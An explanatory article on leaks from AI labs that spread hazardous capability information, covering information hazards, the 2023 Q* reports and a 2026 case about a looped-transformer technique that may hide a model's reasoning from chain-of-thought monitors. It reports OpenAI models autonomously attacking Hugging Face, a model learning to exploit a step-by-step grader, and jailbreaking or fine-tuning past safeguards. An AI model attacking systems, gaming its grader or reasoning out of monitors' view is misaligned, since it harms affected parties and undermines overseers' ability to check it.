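# Disclosures about AI labs that spread hazardous capability information

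## How a disclosure can be dangerous because of what it says

Disclosures about companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can expose misconduct and danger, but some also spread information that helps people build or misuse powerful AI systems. Suppose a researcher discovers that a new training method makes her company's models far better at breaking into computers, and that managers have skipped the safety tests they promised to run. The emails and test reports that prove this also describe the training method step by step. If she gives these documents to a newspaper that prints them, readers will learn the method as well as the fact that managers skipped the tests.

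### Basic terms

A disclosure is any release of non-public information about an AI lab, authorised or not. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure, whatever its motive. In whistleblowing, an insider discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger so that someone can act on it. An employee who reports a problem to a regulator through a legal channel is whistleblowing, but may not be leaking. Selling an employer's code to a rival is only leaking.

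The word "danger" belongs in that definition because much of what worries AI insiders breaks no law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections are too narrow because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

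OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, organisations that develop frontier models. RAND, an American research institute, defines these as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development. Most of what a frontier lab needs to protect is either model weights or algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run and modify the model. Situational Awareness' essay *Lock Down the Labs* describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server", which a thief can copy like any other file. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes a model better or cheaper to train or run. Both are forms of capability information, which covers what an AI system can do and how it came to do it.

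### Bostrom's information hazards

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The restriction to true information matters because a lab cannot counter a fact with a correction, as it can a false rumour of a breakthrough that might push rivals to hurry.

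Bostrom distinguished six "modes" in which information can carry risk. Five of them matter for AI labs:

- A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A file of model weights is the plainest AI example.
- An idea hazard needs no detail, because a prepared recipient can work out the rest. One sentence about a new way of training models might be enough for a rival lab.
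- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. A leaked memo might reveal which of a hundred published attack methods most worries a lab's security team.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, including a firm's processes or structure. A rival could imitate a leaked plan of how a lab divides its research between people and AI agents.
- A signalling hazard comes from what an act of communication reveals about the sender. If a cautious senior researcher resigns without explanation, outsiders may infer that the lab has built something alarming.

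(The sixth, evocation hazard, concerns vivid wording that stirs up harmful states of mind, and has little bearing here.)

Attention hazards explain why "it was already public" is an incomplete defence. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary has a huge number of possible ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the most promising ones shortens the search. Heavy-handed secrecy can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a lab that rushes to court over a leaked document signals that the document is genuine.

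Calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to keep it secret. Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can cause harm, but he didn't estimate how common those harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist, because ignorance is often more dangerous. He also warned that "secrecy breeds corruption" and that restrictions on information have historically tended to serve special interests.

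### Four kinds of capability information

Four kinds of content come up repeatedly in disclosures about AI labs. The first is just the news that something works, as in the 2023 reports about an OpenAI project called Q*. The second is the technique itself, which was an issue in the 2026 reports about OpenAI's Astra. The third is model weights, such as those of Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023. The fourth is dangerous results that a model has found, which were the subject of the 2026 warnings about encryption. The table ranks these roughly, with the most directly usable at the top.

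| Content | What the recipient still needs | What can limit the harm after release |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Computers that can run the model | Very little, since copies persist |
| A dangerous result | Some skill, or almost nothing if the result includes working instructions | A repair, where one exists |
| A technique | Computing power, data and engineers | Time, as others rediscover or surpass it |
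| News that something works | The method, and everything needed to apply it | Time, as the method becomes common knowledge |

Retracting any of these disclosures doesn't make people forget what they learned. The disclosures differ in how valuable the information is to the people who have it, and for how long.

Weights come first because someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model and adapt it with no further research and development, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this offers limited protection once the weights are out. Users can get past the safeguards by fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) or by jailbreaking (writing prompts that trick the model), according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose developers publish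 the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

Dangerous results are the hardest disclosures to classify because the danger depends on how easily the problem can be fixed and how much detail is disclosed. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can issue a fix, and knowledge of the flaw becomes nearly useless once users install it. A weakness in a widely used encryption method could take years to repair because so many devices and archives depend on it. There may be no fix for a new way to make a pathogen more contagious. The level of detail matters just as much. "Our model found a serious flaw in this program" is mostly an attention hazard, whereas working attack code is a data hazard because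 a criminal can use it the same day.

A technique is most valuable to those who already have the resources to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to answer better. A thief who had obtained the core of this method before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model he trained from then on. For this reason, the RAND researchers consider some methods more valuable strategically than any single model, though only for an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent. Someone without these could still sell the secret to a better-equipped buyer.

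An important exception is methods that apply only after a model's main training or while the model is running. These tend to be cheap, so a small team or even one person could use them to strengthen a model whose weights are freely available. A leaked method of this kind belongs much higher in the ranking than a new recipe for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Better methods can reduce the computing power needed to build a capable AI model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That figure combines all the field's improvements, most of them published, so it doesn't show how much any one leak would help. The researchers also point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with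 leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. They attribute this at least in part to better methods. However, DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Techniques are also hard to contain. Experts at a workshop told the RAND team that the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, is an idea compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The team found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to defend. Some methods stay valuable for years and others for only weeks, depending on how soon someone else finds the same method or a better one.

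The bottom row of the table covers news that something works. This news gives the recipient nothing to run or copy, but it is useful because it removes doubt. A lab that had been hesitating between several lines of research now knows that one of them works.

### Race-fuelling and proliferation

A disclosure can cause proliferation, the spread of a usable capability to people who did not have it, most clearly when model weights leak. It can also cause race-fuelling, which means leading rivals to spend more or move faster, without necessarily giving them a method. News of a breakthrough is the clear example, because it can do harm by removing doubt about what is possible, even if it doesn't immediately make anyone more capable. A leaked technique may well do both.

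Disclosing even mundane information might intensify a race between AI labs. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss the models that labs use in-house to speed up their own research. They warn that if a lab announced a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to accelerate. The warning is plausible, but they give no case in which this happened. They still want labs to report such shifts in some form, because outsiders can use the same figure to judge how quickly a lab is automating AI research.

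Race-fuelling involves the handful of organisations that can afford to compete at the frontier, and the danger is that they cut back on testing and security to keep up. Proliferation can reach criminals and hobbyists who would never train a frontier model. Removing technical detail often helps against proliferation, but it helps much less against race-fuelling because the headline alone causes the harm. The remaining options for race-fuelling are to delay the news, make the numbers less precise or tell only a regulator. The natural measure of both harms is lead time, meaning how much sooner a rival or attacker gains a capability because of the disclosure.

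Bostrom separates both of these harms from a loss to the lab, which he calls an intellectual property hazard: a firm's competitive position weakens because a rival obtains its secrets. The public may have no reason to mind such a loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the spread of broad improvements in AI usually hurts the company that made them, but that whether it hurts society is highly contested. A lab that objects to a disclosure on grounds of public safety therefore has to show more than that the disclosure would help a competitor.

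A leader's rapid progress may also fuel a race, as leaks do. In a passage about weapons research, Bostrom suggested that secrets may escape faster as the leader pulls further ahead, so rapid progress speeds up both sides without changing the gap between them. If AI works the same way, some of the acceleration that labs might blame on disclosures comes from their own pace.

### Evidence of wrongdoing

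The researcher in the opening example wants to show that managers knew about a danger and broke a promise. Evidence of wrongdoing shows who knew what, when they knew it, and which rule or commitment they broke. In principle, this is separate from information about what an AI system can do, and sometimes it is separate in practice too. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. An employee could repeat this outside the company without revealing anything about how the technology works. Saunders also describes the reverse, in which an employee fills a whistleblowing form with trade secrets unrelated to any concern, hoping that somebody will leak them.

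*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) similarly distinguishes transparency about evidence from transparency about capability. It compares this to how drug companies publish their trial protocols and side-effect data but don't disclose how they synthesise the drug.

The comparison only partly holds for AI, because proof that a model is dangerous can also help someone who wants to do harm. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about the government institutes that test AI models, considers what would happen if their detailed test methods leaked. To find out whether a model can help with an attack, testers have to coax that help out of it, and a malicious reader could follow the same steps. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that knowing what a model was trained on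 helps outside evaluators infer which dangerous abilities it may have picked up, but that sharing this information increases security risks and the risk to the company's intellectual property.

Evidence of negligence can also be mixed with hazardous detail simply because the two were recorded together. A whistleblower who alleges negligence needs the test results to show that the danger is real, and the engineers who ran the tests may have discussed the results, the method and the missed deadline in the same email thread. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that people who report risks should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily", but leaves open how much is necessary. Sometimes the discloser can redact the hazardous detail and leave the rest intact. Where that detail is itself the proof, the discloser can instead make a sealed disclosure, which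 gives the sensitive part only to a recipient who is bound to keep it confidential. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a similar division for assessments of AI risk, with general findings for a broad audience and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies.

The danger does not depend on why the discloser acted. One of the imaginary employees in Saunders' essay complains about her manager when her company issues its monthly invitation to post about safety work. Her post serves no public purpose, but it also gives a rival lab or a criminal nothing to use. The researcher with the emails has an excellent reason to speak and could still do serious damage. The "unilateralist's curse" adds to this risk, because a secret that many people hold tends to come out through whichever of them most underestimates the danger. Permission makes no difference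 to the hazard either, since a model's weights are as useful to a criminal when the lab publishes them as when a thief does.

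## Reports that a breakthrough exists: Q* in 2023

In November 2023, news outlets reported that OpenAI had made a breakthrough on its Q* project (pronounced "Q-star"). None of them described the method in enough detail for a rival to copy it, so a rival could learn mainly that something had worked.

### How news of success changes a rival's decision

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to start a project that will either work or fail. In a simple model, it invests if the chance of success (p) times the payoff (V) exceeds the cost (C):

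p × V > C

Suppose the lab sees a 0.10 chance of a $500 million payoff from a $100 million investment. The expected payoff is $50 million, less than the cost, so the lab doesn't invest. It would invest only if the chance were above 0.20.

Now the lab hears that a competitor has succeeded. How much the lab should raise its estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the method works than if it doesn't. Rumours of AI breakthroughs circulate even when there hasn't been one, so an anonymous post might have a ratio of 2. An article by experienced reporters with sources inside the company might have a ratio of 6.

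To update its estimate, the lab converts the chance to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back. A chance of 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9. The weak rumour raises the odds to 2 to 9, a chance of 2/11, or about 0.18. The credible report instead raises them to 6 to 9, a chance of 0.40.

| What the lab has heard | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success | Expected payoff | Invest at a cost of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
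| Nothing | 1 | 0.10 | 50 | No |
| A weak rumour | 2 | 0.18 | 91 | No |
| A credible report | 6 | 0.40 | 200 | Yes |

In this illustrative example, a second, independent rumour with a ratio of 2 would raise the combined ratio to 4 and the chance to 0.31, which is enough to justify investing. Two articles that rely on the same source should count as one rumour, and a lab that mistakes them for independent reports will overreact.

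The news matters most to labs that are already close to investing. A lab that put the chance at 0.30 was going to invest anyway, and one that put it at 0.02 would still hold back, because the credible report raises its estimate only to about 0.11.

News can also change the payoff a rival expects. A warning that a discovery could threaten humanity also suggests the discovery is very powerful. If that doubles the expected payoff to 1,000, even the weak rumour justifies the investment. But a lab that expects to come second may expect to earn less. If the payoff falls to 200, the credible report is no longer enough, since 0.40 × 200 is 80. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had this kind of deterrence in mind when he told the company's board in an October 2022 email that a release would help "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new efforts to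 raise money. The email emerged in a 2026 court case and is quoted on Simon Willison's weblog.

### What the reports claimed

Rumours about OpenAI circulated well before the main reports. In mid-September 2023 a pseudonymous leaker, "Jimmy Apples", posted that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) internally. OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems that are smarter than humans. Altman repeated the claim on Reddit, then edited his post to say he was only playing along with a meme, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*.

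On 16 November, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that four times in OpenAI's history, most recently in the previous couple of weeks, he had been in the room when its researchers pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) suggested that he may have meant Q*. The board fired Altman on 17 November. He returned on 21 November, after more than 700 employees threatened to quit.

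Reuters published the main report, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, on 22 November. Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) wrote that several staff researchers had sent the board a letter before the firing. Two anonymous sources said the researchers had warned in the letter of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of them said Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students. This was notable because language models of the time often failed at problems with only one right answer. The source said the results had made researchers very optimistic.

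The evidence for the letter was thin. Tong and colleagues hadn't seen it and couldn't verify what Q* could do, and its supposed writers didn't respond. The reporters' sources didn't specify the safety concerns in the letter, and described it as one item on a longer list of the board's grievances. In another version of the Reuters article, the researchers "wrote" the letter rather than "sent" it, which leaves open whether it reached the board.

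A source said that Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, had told employees about Q* and the letter. OpenAI replied that she had told them what the media were about to report, without commenting on whether it was accurate. If so, her message only repeated what reporters had asked about, and a rival who treated it as independent confirmation would have counted the same rumour twice.

The Information published its own report the same day, about the breakthrough rather than the letter. Its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo wrote a follow-up, *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*, which described Q* as a model that could solve maths problems it hadn't seen before. She called that "a big deal", but also quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, who mocked the excitement.

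The Information's reporting probably gave rivals the most useful technical hint. According to The Decoder, it revealed that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to give a language model more time and computing power to produce an answer. That description is far from a recipe, but it points to a research direction, which news of success alone would not.

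Alex Heath of The Verge contradicted Reuters about the letter, citing a person familiar with the matter who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no role in the firing. *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'*, a blog post from that week, noted that Heath had one source and Reuters two, and that the dispute was about the letter and its role in the firing, not whether the breakthrough was real. A rival lab would therefore have had little reason to lower its estimate of Q*. Two people familiar with the project soon confirmed to Karen Hao of The Atlantic that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to maths, though they doubted that it justified existential dread.

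Altman provided further confirmation the following week. When The Verge asked him about Q*, he answered, "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak", as BGR reported. The Decoder took this as indirect confirmation, since he could have dismissed a made-up story. His answer is an example of Bostrom's signalling hazard, because "leak" implies that at least some of the information was genuine. Altman still wouldn't discuss the project in a later interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Futurism.

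### Why the board fired Altman

Later evidence suggests that the board fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, and that Q* played little or no part. Helen Toner, one of the directors behind the decision, wrote when she resigned in late November 2023 that it had been about the board's ability to supervise the company. She denied that the directors had wanted to slow down OpenAI's work.

The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors did not act because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, and found that the board had the right to fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A committee of OpenAI's new board commissioned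 the review and released only a summary, so this evidence would be fairly weak on its own. It is more persuasive because the directors who fired Altman, who had no reason to protect him, gave much the same explanation. In May 2024, Toner said that all four of them had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", as Fortune (2024) reported.

Sutskever's testimony is especially relevant because he was one of those four directors and reportedly also led the research behind Q*. Lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025 for a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused Altman of betraying the organization's charitable mission. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the independent directors. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against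 one another. Sutskever had wanted the board to dismiss Altman and had been considering this for at least a year. His doubts about Altman therefore began long before the research progress that Altman described as only a couple of weeks old.

The complaints about Altman and safety concerned whether the board could believe what it was told, not a dangerous discovery of the kind Reuters described. One section of the memo accused him of lying to Murati about a colleague's view on the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted that he had heard this only from Murati and hadn't checked it with the colleague. Toner has also said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

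*Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner told the jury at the 2026 trial there had been "no one single cause" for Altman's firing. She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever confirmed his memo again, and said he had later backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman denied being dishonest. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether the board was right to fire Altman.

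The researchers' letter may still have existed, even if it didn't influence the directors. One guess is that Reuters' sources heard a garbled account of Sutskever's memo, but that fits poorly with their description of a letter by several researchers about a scientific discovery.

### Whether the leak helped rivals

Many of the ideas that outsiders associated with Q* were already public. In May 2023, OpenAI researchers including Sutskever published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper on process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Researchers had also known since 2022 that language models do better when told to "think step by step", as Willison notes in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

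Google DeepMind, OpenAI's largest rival, was working along similar lines. Earlier in 2023, its head, Demis Hassabis, had told Wired that the company's forthcoming Gemini model would combine language abilities with some of the strengths of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Under the investment model, Google DeepMind had probably passed the threshold before the leak. The news could have made more difference to smaller labs and investors who were still undecided.

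The reports led outsiders to guess at the method. The Decoder listed several candidates, including process reward models, the trial-and-error method Q-learning, and Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program explores many possible continuations before choosing one. It also said that test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, was likely to be important. A lab that followed these guesses would have had one very good lead and several doubtful ones.

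OpenAI itself removed most of the uncertainty on 12 September 2024, when it released an early version of its o1 model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the country's mathematical olympiad. OpenAI also revealed its general approach, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the model to use a chain of thought, a written series of reasoning steps. The model's performance improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm, and it hid the full chain of thought from users, as the forum post *OpenAI o1* points out.

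The release of o1 was a much stronger signal than the Q* reports because people could try the model themselves. If the release had a likelihood ratio of 100, the lab in the example would raise its estimate from 0.10 to about 0.92. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Q*, so it doesn't establish that o1 grew out of that project, but the two share people and subject matter. Hunter Lightman, the first author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, worked on o1, which was called Project Strawberry, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

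DeepSeek matched o1 on many reasoning tests about four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains the method. To make the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave one of its existing language models problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and simple rules scored them for correctness and format. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average for that problem. Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1, which had additional training, scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for a December 2024 version of o1.

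DeepSeek's researchers credit o1 as the first model to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought. They cite OpenAI's o1 announcement and *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but none of the news reports about Q*. This is only weak evidence that the reports didn't influence them, since scientists rarely cite rumours even when they have acted on them.

The failures that *DeepSeek-R1* describes are more informative. The researchers tried both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search, two of the most popular guesses about Q*. With process reward models, the model learned to exploit the step-by-step grader instead of reasoning better, and the benefits did not justify the extra computation. Tree search struggled because there are vastly more ways to continue a text than there are moves in a board game. The researchers added that others might still make these methods work. But at least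 for DeepSeek, the guesses that followed the leak were poor predictions of what would succeed.

The leak also does not explain DeepSeek's interest in mathematical reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* lists among the team's previous work *Math-Shepherd*, a December 2023 paper about a program that checks mathematical solutions step by step. That paper appeared within a month of the Q* reports, so the project was almost certainly under way before them. The reports might still have persuaded the company's managers to spend more on it, but there is no evidence that they did.

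The o1 release also limits how much lead time the leak could have given anyone. A rival who started work because of the Q* reports, rather than waiting for OpenAI's own announcement, would have gained less than ten months. Most would have gained less, given how much was already public. DeepSeek's timing is consistent with the idea that o1 sped up replication, but even this isn't certain, because the company may have been close to the same result already. (Whether it also learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation, is a separate question.)

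The documented effects of the leak are therefore modest. It drew wide publicity, prompted many guesses about the method and led to a partial confirmation from Altman. As far as the public record shows, no lab changed its budget or research plans because of it. Labs seldom explain such decisions, so the leak may have intensified the race in ways the public couldn't see, but claims that the Q* reports started the competition in reasoning models are speculation.

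### What accountability the leak produced

The leak did little to hold anyone to account. If the letter existed, the public would have benefited most from knowing what the researchers feared, which precautions they thought were missing and how managers had responded. The sources instead passed on the project's name, what it could do and the claim that it might threaten humanity. A regulator would have had no document, named witness or broken commitment with which to start an investigation.

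The sources may still have had good reasons for speaking to reporters. By the time the story appeared, Altman was back, and Toner and another director who had voted to fire him, Tasha McCauley, were leaving the board. An employee who had counted on the board to deal with a danger might reasonably have concluded that nobody inside the company would. But the sources could have told reporters that researchers had raised safety concerns about an unreleased system without mentioning its results in maths. This would have given rivals less information, and the public would have lost almost nothing it needed to judge OpenAI's conduct.

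When WilmerHale finished its review of the firing in March 2024, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. It presented the hotline as part of wider governance changes, not as a response to the Q* story. The company also continued to act against suspected leakers, and in 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an unrelated disclosure.

Sutskever's memo explained more about what had gone wrong at OpenAI than the leak did. He had sent it to the directors as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, and it became public through the court case. The passages that lawyers read to him describe how Altman treated his colleagues, with screenshots as evidence, and contain nothing that would help a rival build a better model.

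## A technique revealed with a safety concern: OpenAI's Astra in 2026

The Q* reports told rivals that OpenAI had made progress, but little about how. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a news article about safety published on 1 September 2026, also named the method. It reported that an innovative technique called recurrent depth had improved OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model, and that Astra would reveal less of its "thinking" as a result. The technique was only partly an algorithmic secret, since academics had already published the idea but OpenAI hadn't said it was using it.

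### What the article revealed

The next day, the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西) published a detailed summary, *突发：OpenAI Astra模型被曝安全风险* ("Breaking: safety risk reported in OpenAI's Astra model", 2026). According to this summary, a person familiar with the project told The Information that OpenAI's approach resembled one that researchers in Europe and the United States had published in 2025. Insiders said that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique so that Astra still wrote out clear reasoning for researchers to monitor. Developers worried that others who copied the technique might not show the same restraint.

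A rival could therefore learn the technique's name, which paper to read, and that a leading lab had used the technique successfully in its flagship model. The article apparently left out how many times Astra repeats its layers, since outside experts were still guessing the number afterwards. The Information didn't name its sources, and the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 deny being the source.

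On the day the article appeared, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and write attacks on well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

### How recurrent depth works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers using its own weights. In an ordinary model, the numbers go through each layer once per token.

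A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, reuses some or all of its layers before it chooses the token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, explains the mechanism in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). His main example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model whose developers released its weights in July 2026. It works as follows:

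1. The numbers pass through 22 layers, each with its own weights.
2. The model sends the result back to the first layer, and it passes through the same 22 layers again.
3. After these 44 steps, the model chooses a token and adds it to the text.
4. The process starts again for the next token.

Nanbeige stores the weights of 22 layers and runs each token through them twice. It therefore does about as much computation per token as a 44-layer model and needs as much working memory for earlier tokens, so looping only saves space for weights. Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes because a third improved the model too little to be worth adding.

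A looped model can still write out its reasoning token by token if its developers have trained it to, but it does more computation between tokens, and no text records that computation. TechCrunch wrote, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), that the technique lets Astra "operate outside of the sequential thinking" of most reasoning models. This description is imprecise, because the additional computation also runs in sequence.

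Looping is also a limited form of hidden reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from 2 September, contrasts it with older recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state forward from each token to the next. There, unwritten reasoning could build up over a whole answer. A looped transformer normally repeats its computation on one token and then carries forward only what an ordinary transformer would, so the number of repetitions limits how much unwritten reasoning it can do.

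### Why the article alarmed safety researchers

AI companies read their models' chains of thought to check that agents aren't doing anything unauthorised. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. He called OpenAI's use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless" (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

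OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours. He blamed "confused reporting" and said he didn't want it to start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He said the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", released in 2023. Depth is roughly the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Researchers including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni soon made similar statements.

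Pachocki's answer neither confirmed nor denied that Astra was looped. Raschka pointed out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the description equally well, but he still thought it highly likely that Astra used some form of looping. OpenAI disputed that the technique had made Astra's reasoning less transparent. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said this wasn't intentional.

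There are good reasons to doubt that looping was to blame. More capable models generally need fewer written steps because they make fewer mistakes. Raschka compares two earlier OpenAI models, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna used 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, yet few people concluded that Sol was dangerously opaque. Astra's system card, the safety document released with it, reports that Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly because it is shorter and less informative, but doesn't show whether looping caused the change. Based on depth alone, a 32-layer model that runs twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once.

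The more serious worry is how much deeper developers could make looped models. An ordinary model's depth is fixed after training, and a deeper successor costs more to train. The number of passes in a looped model may be easier to change. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, said Pachocki's statement was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked whether the company could deploy Astra with much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training. He also asked whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning without writing anything down, and whether the new design would make it natural to add far more depth in later models. Nobody could answer these questions from a single figure for Astra's current depth.

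It is also unclear how reassuring the figure is. Pachocki didn't explain how OpenAI measures depth. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving had been asking specialists in computational complexity whether a limit on depth makes a system safe. So far they had answered that the limit has to be very low to help much, and that a bound in the hundreds is "a fake bound".

Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. The case is unusual because publicising this danger, as the sources wanted to do, could also increase it. Any lab that learned from the article that recurrent depth worked might adopt it with fewer limits. OpenAI's own release could have set the same precedent, but only if outsiders found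 out how Astra worked.

### What rivals already knew

The basic idea dates from 2018, when "Universal Transformers" proposed applying the same layer repeatedly. The Information's source pointed to February 2025 work by Geiping and colleagues, who trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), on 800 billion tokens. Huginn has two opening layers, four shared layers that it repeats and two closing layers. With 32 passes through the shared layers, the average during training, the model stores eight layers but runs the equivalent of 132. The researchers varied the number of passes during training so that users could later choose how much computation to use, which is the kind of adjustable computation that worried Greenblatt. The model could run with as many as 64 passes.

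Other groups had followed. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had released Ouro, which runs through its whole stack of layers four times. In July 2026 researchers described Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters and two passes, and Nanbeige came out the same month. A rival with competent researchers didn't need The Information to learn what a looped transformer was. But it could learn from the article which of many published ideas OpenAI had chosen for a frontier model, and that the choice had worked.

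That was worth knowing because the published evidence conflicted. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models whose central layers ran one, two, four or eight times. They kept the total number of layer steps the same, so a model with more passes had fewer distinct layers. With the same amount of computation, the looped models did worse than the ordinary ones, and the gap widened with more passes. The gap persisted in a test that used about 20 times as much computation as the largest original run.

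*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organisations, reached the opposite conclusion for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to restore the total number of parameters. With computation, parameters and working memory closely matched, the looped version did better at every size they tested, up to 54 billion parameters.

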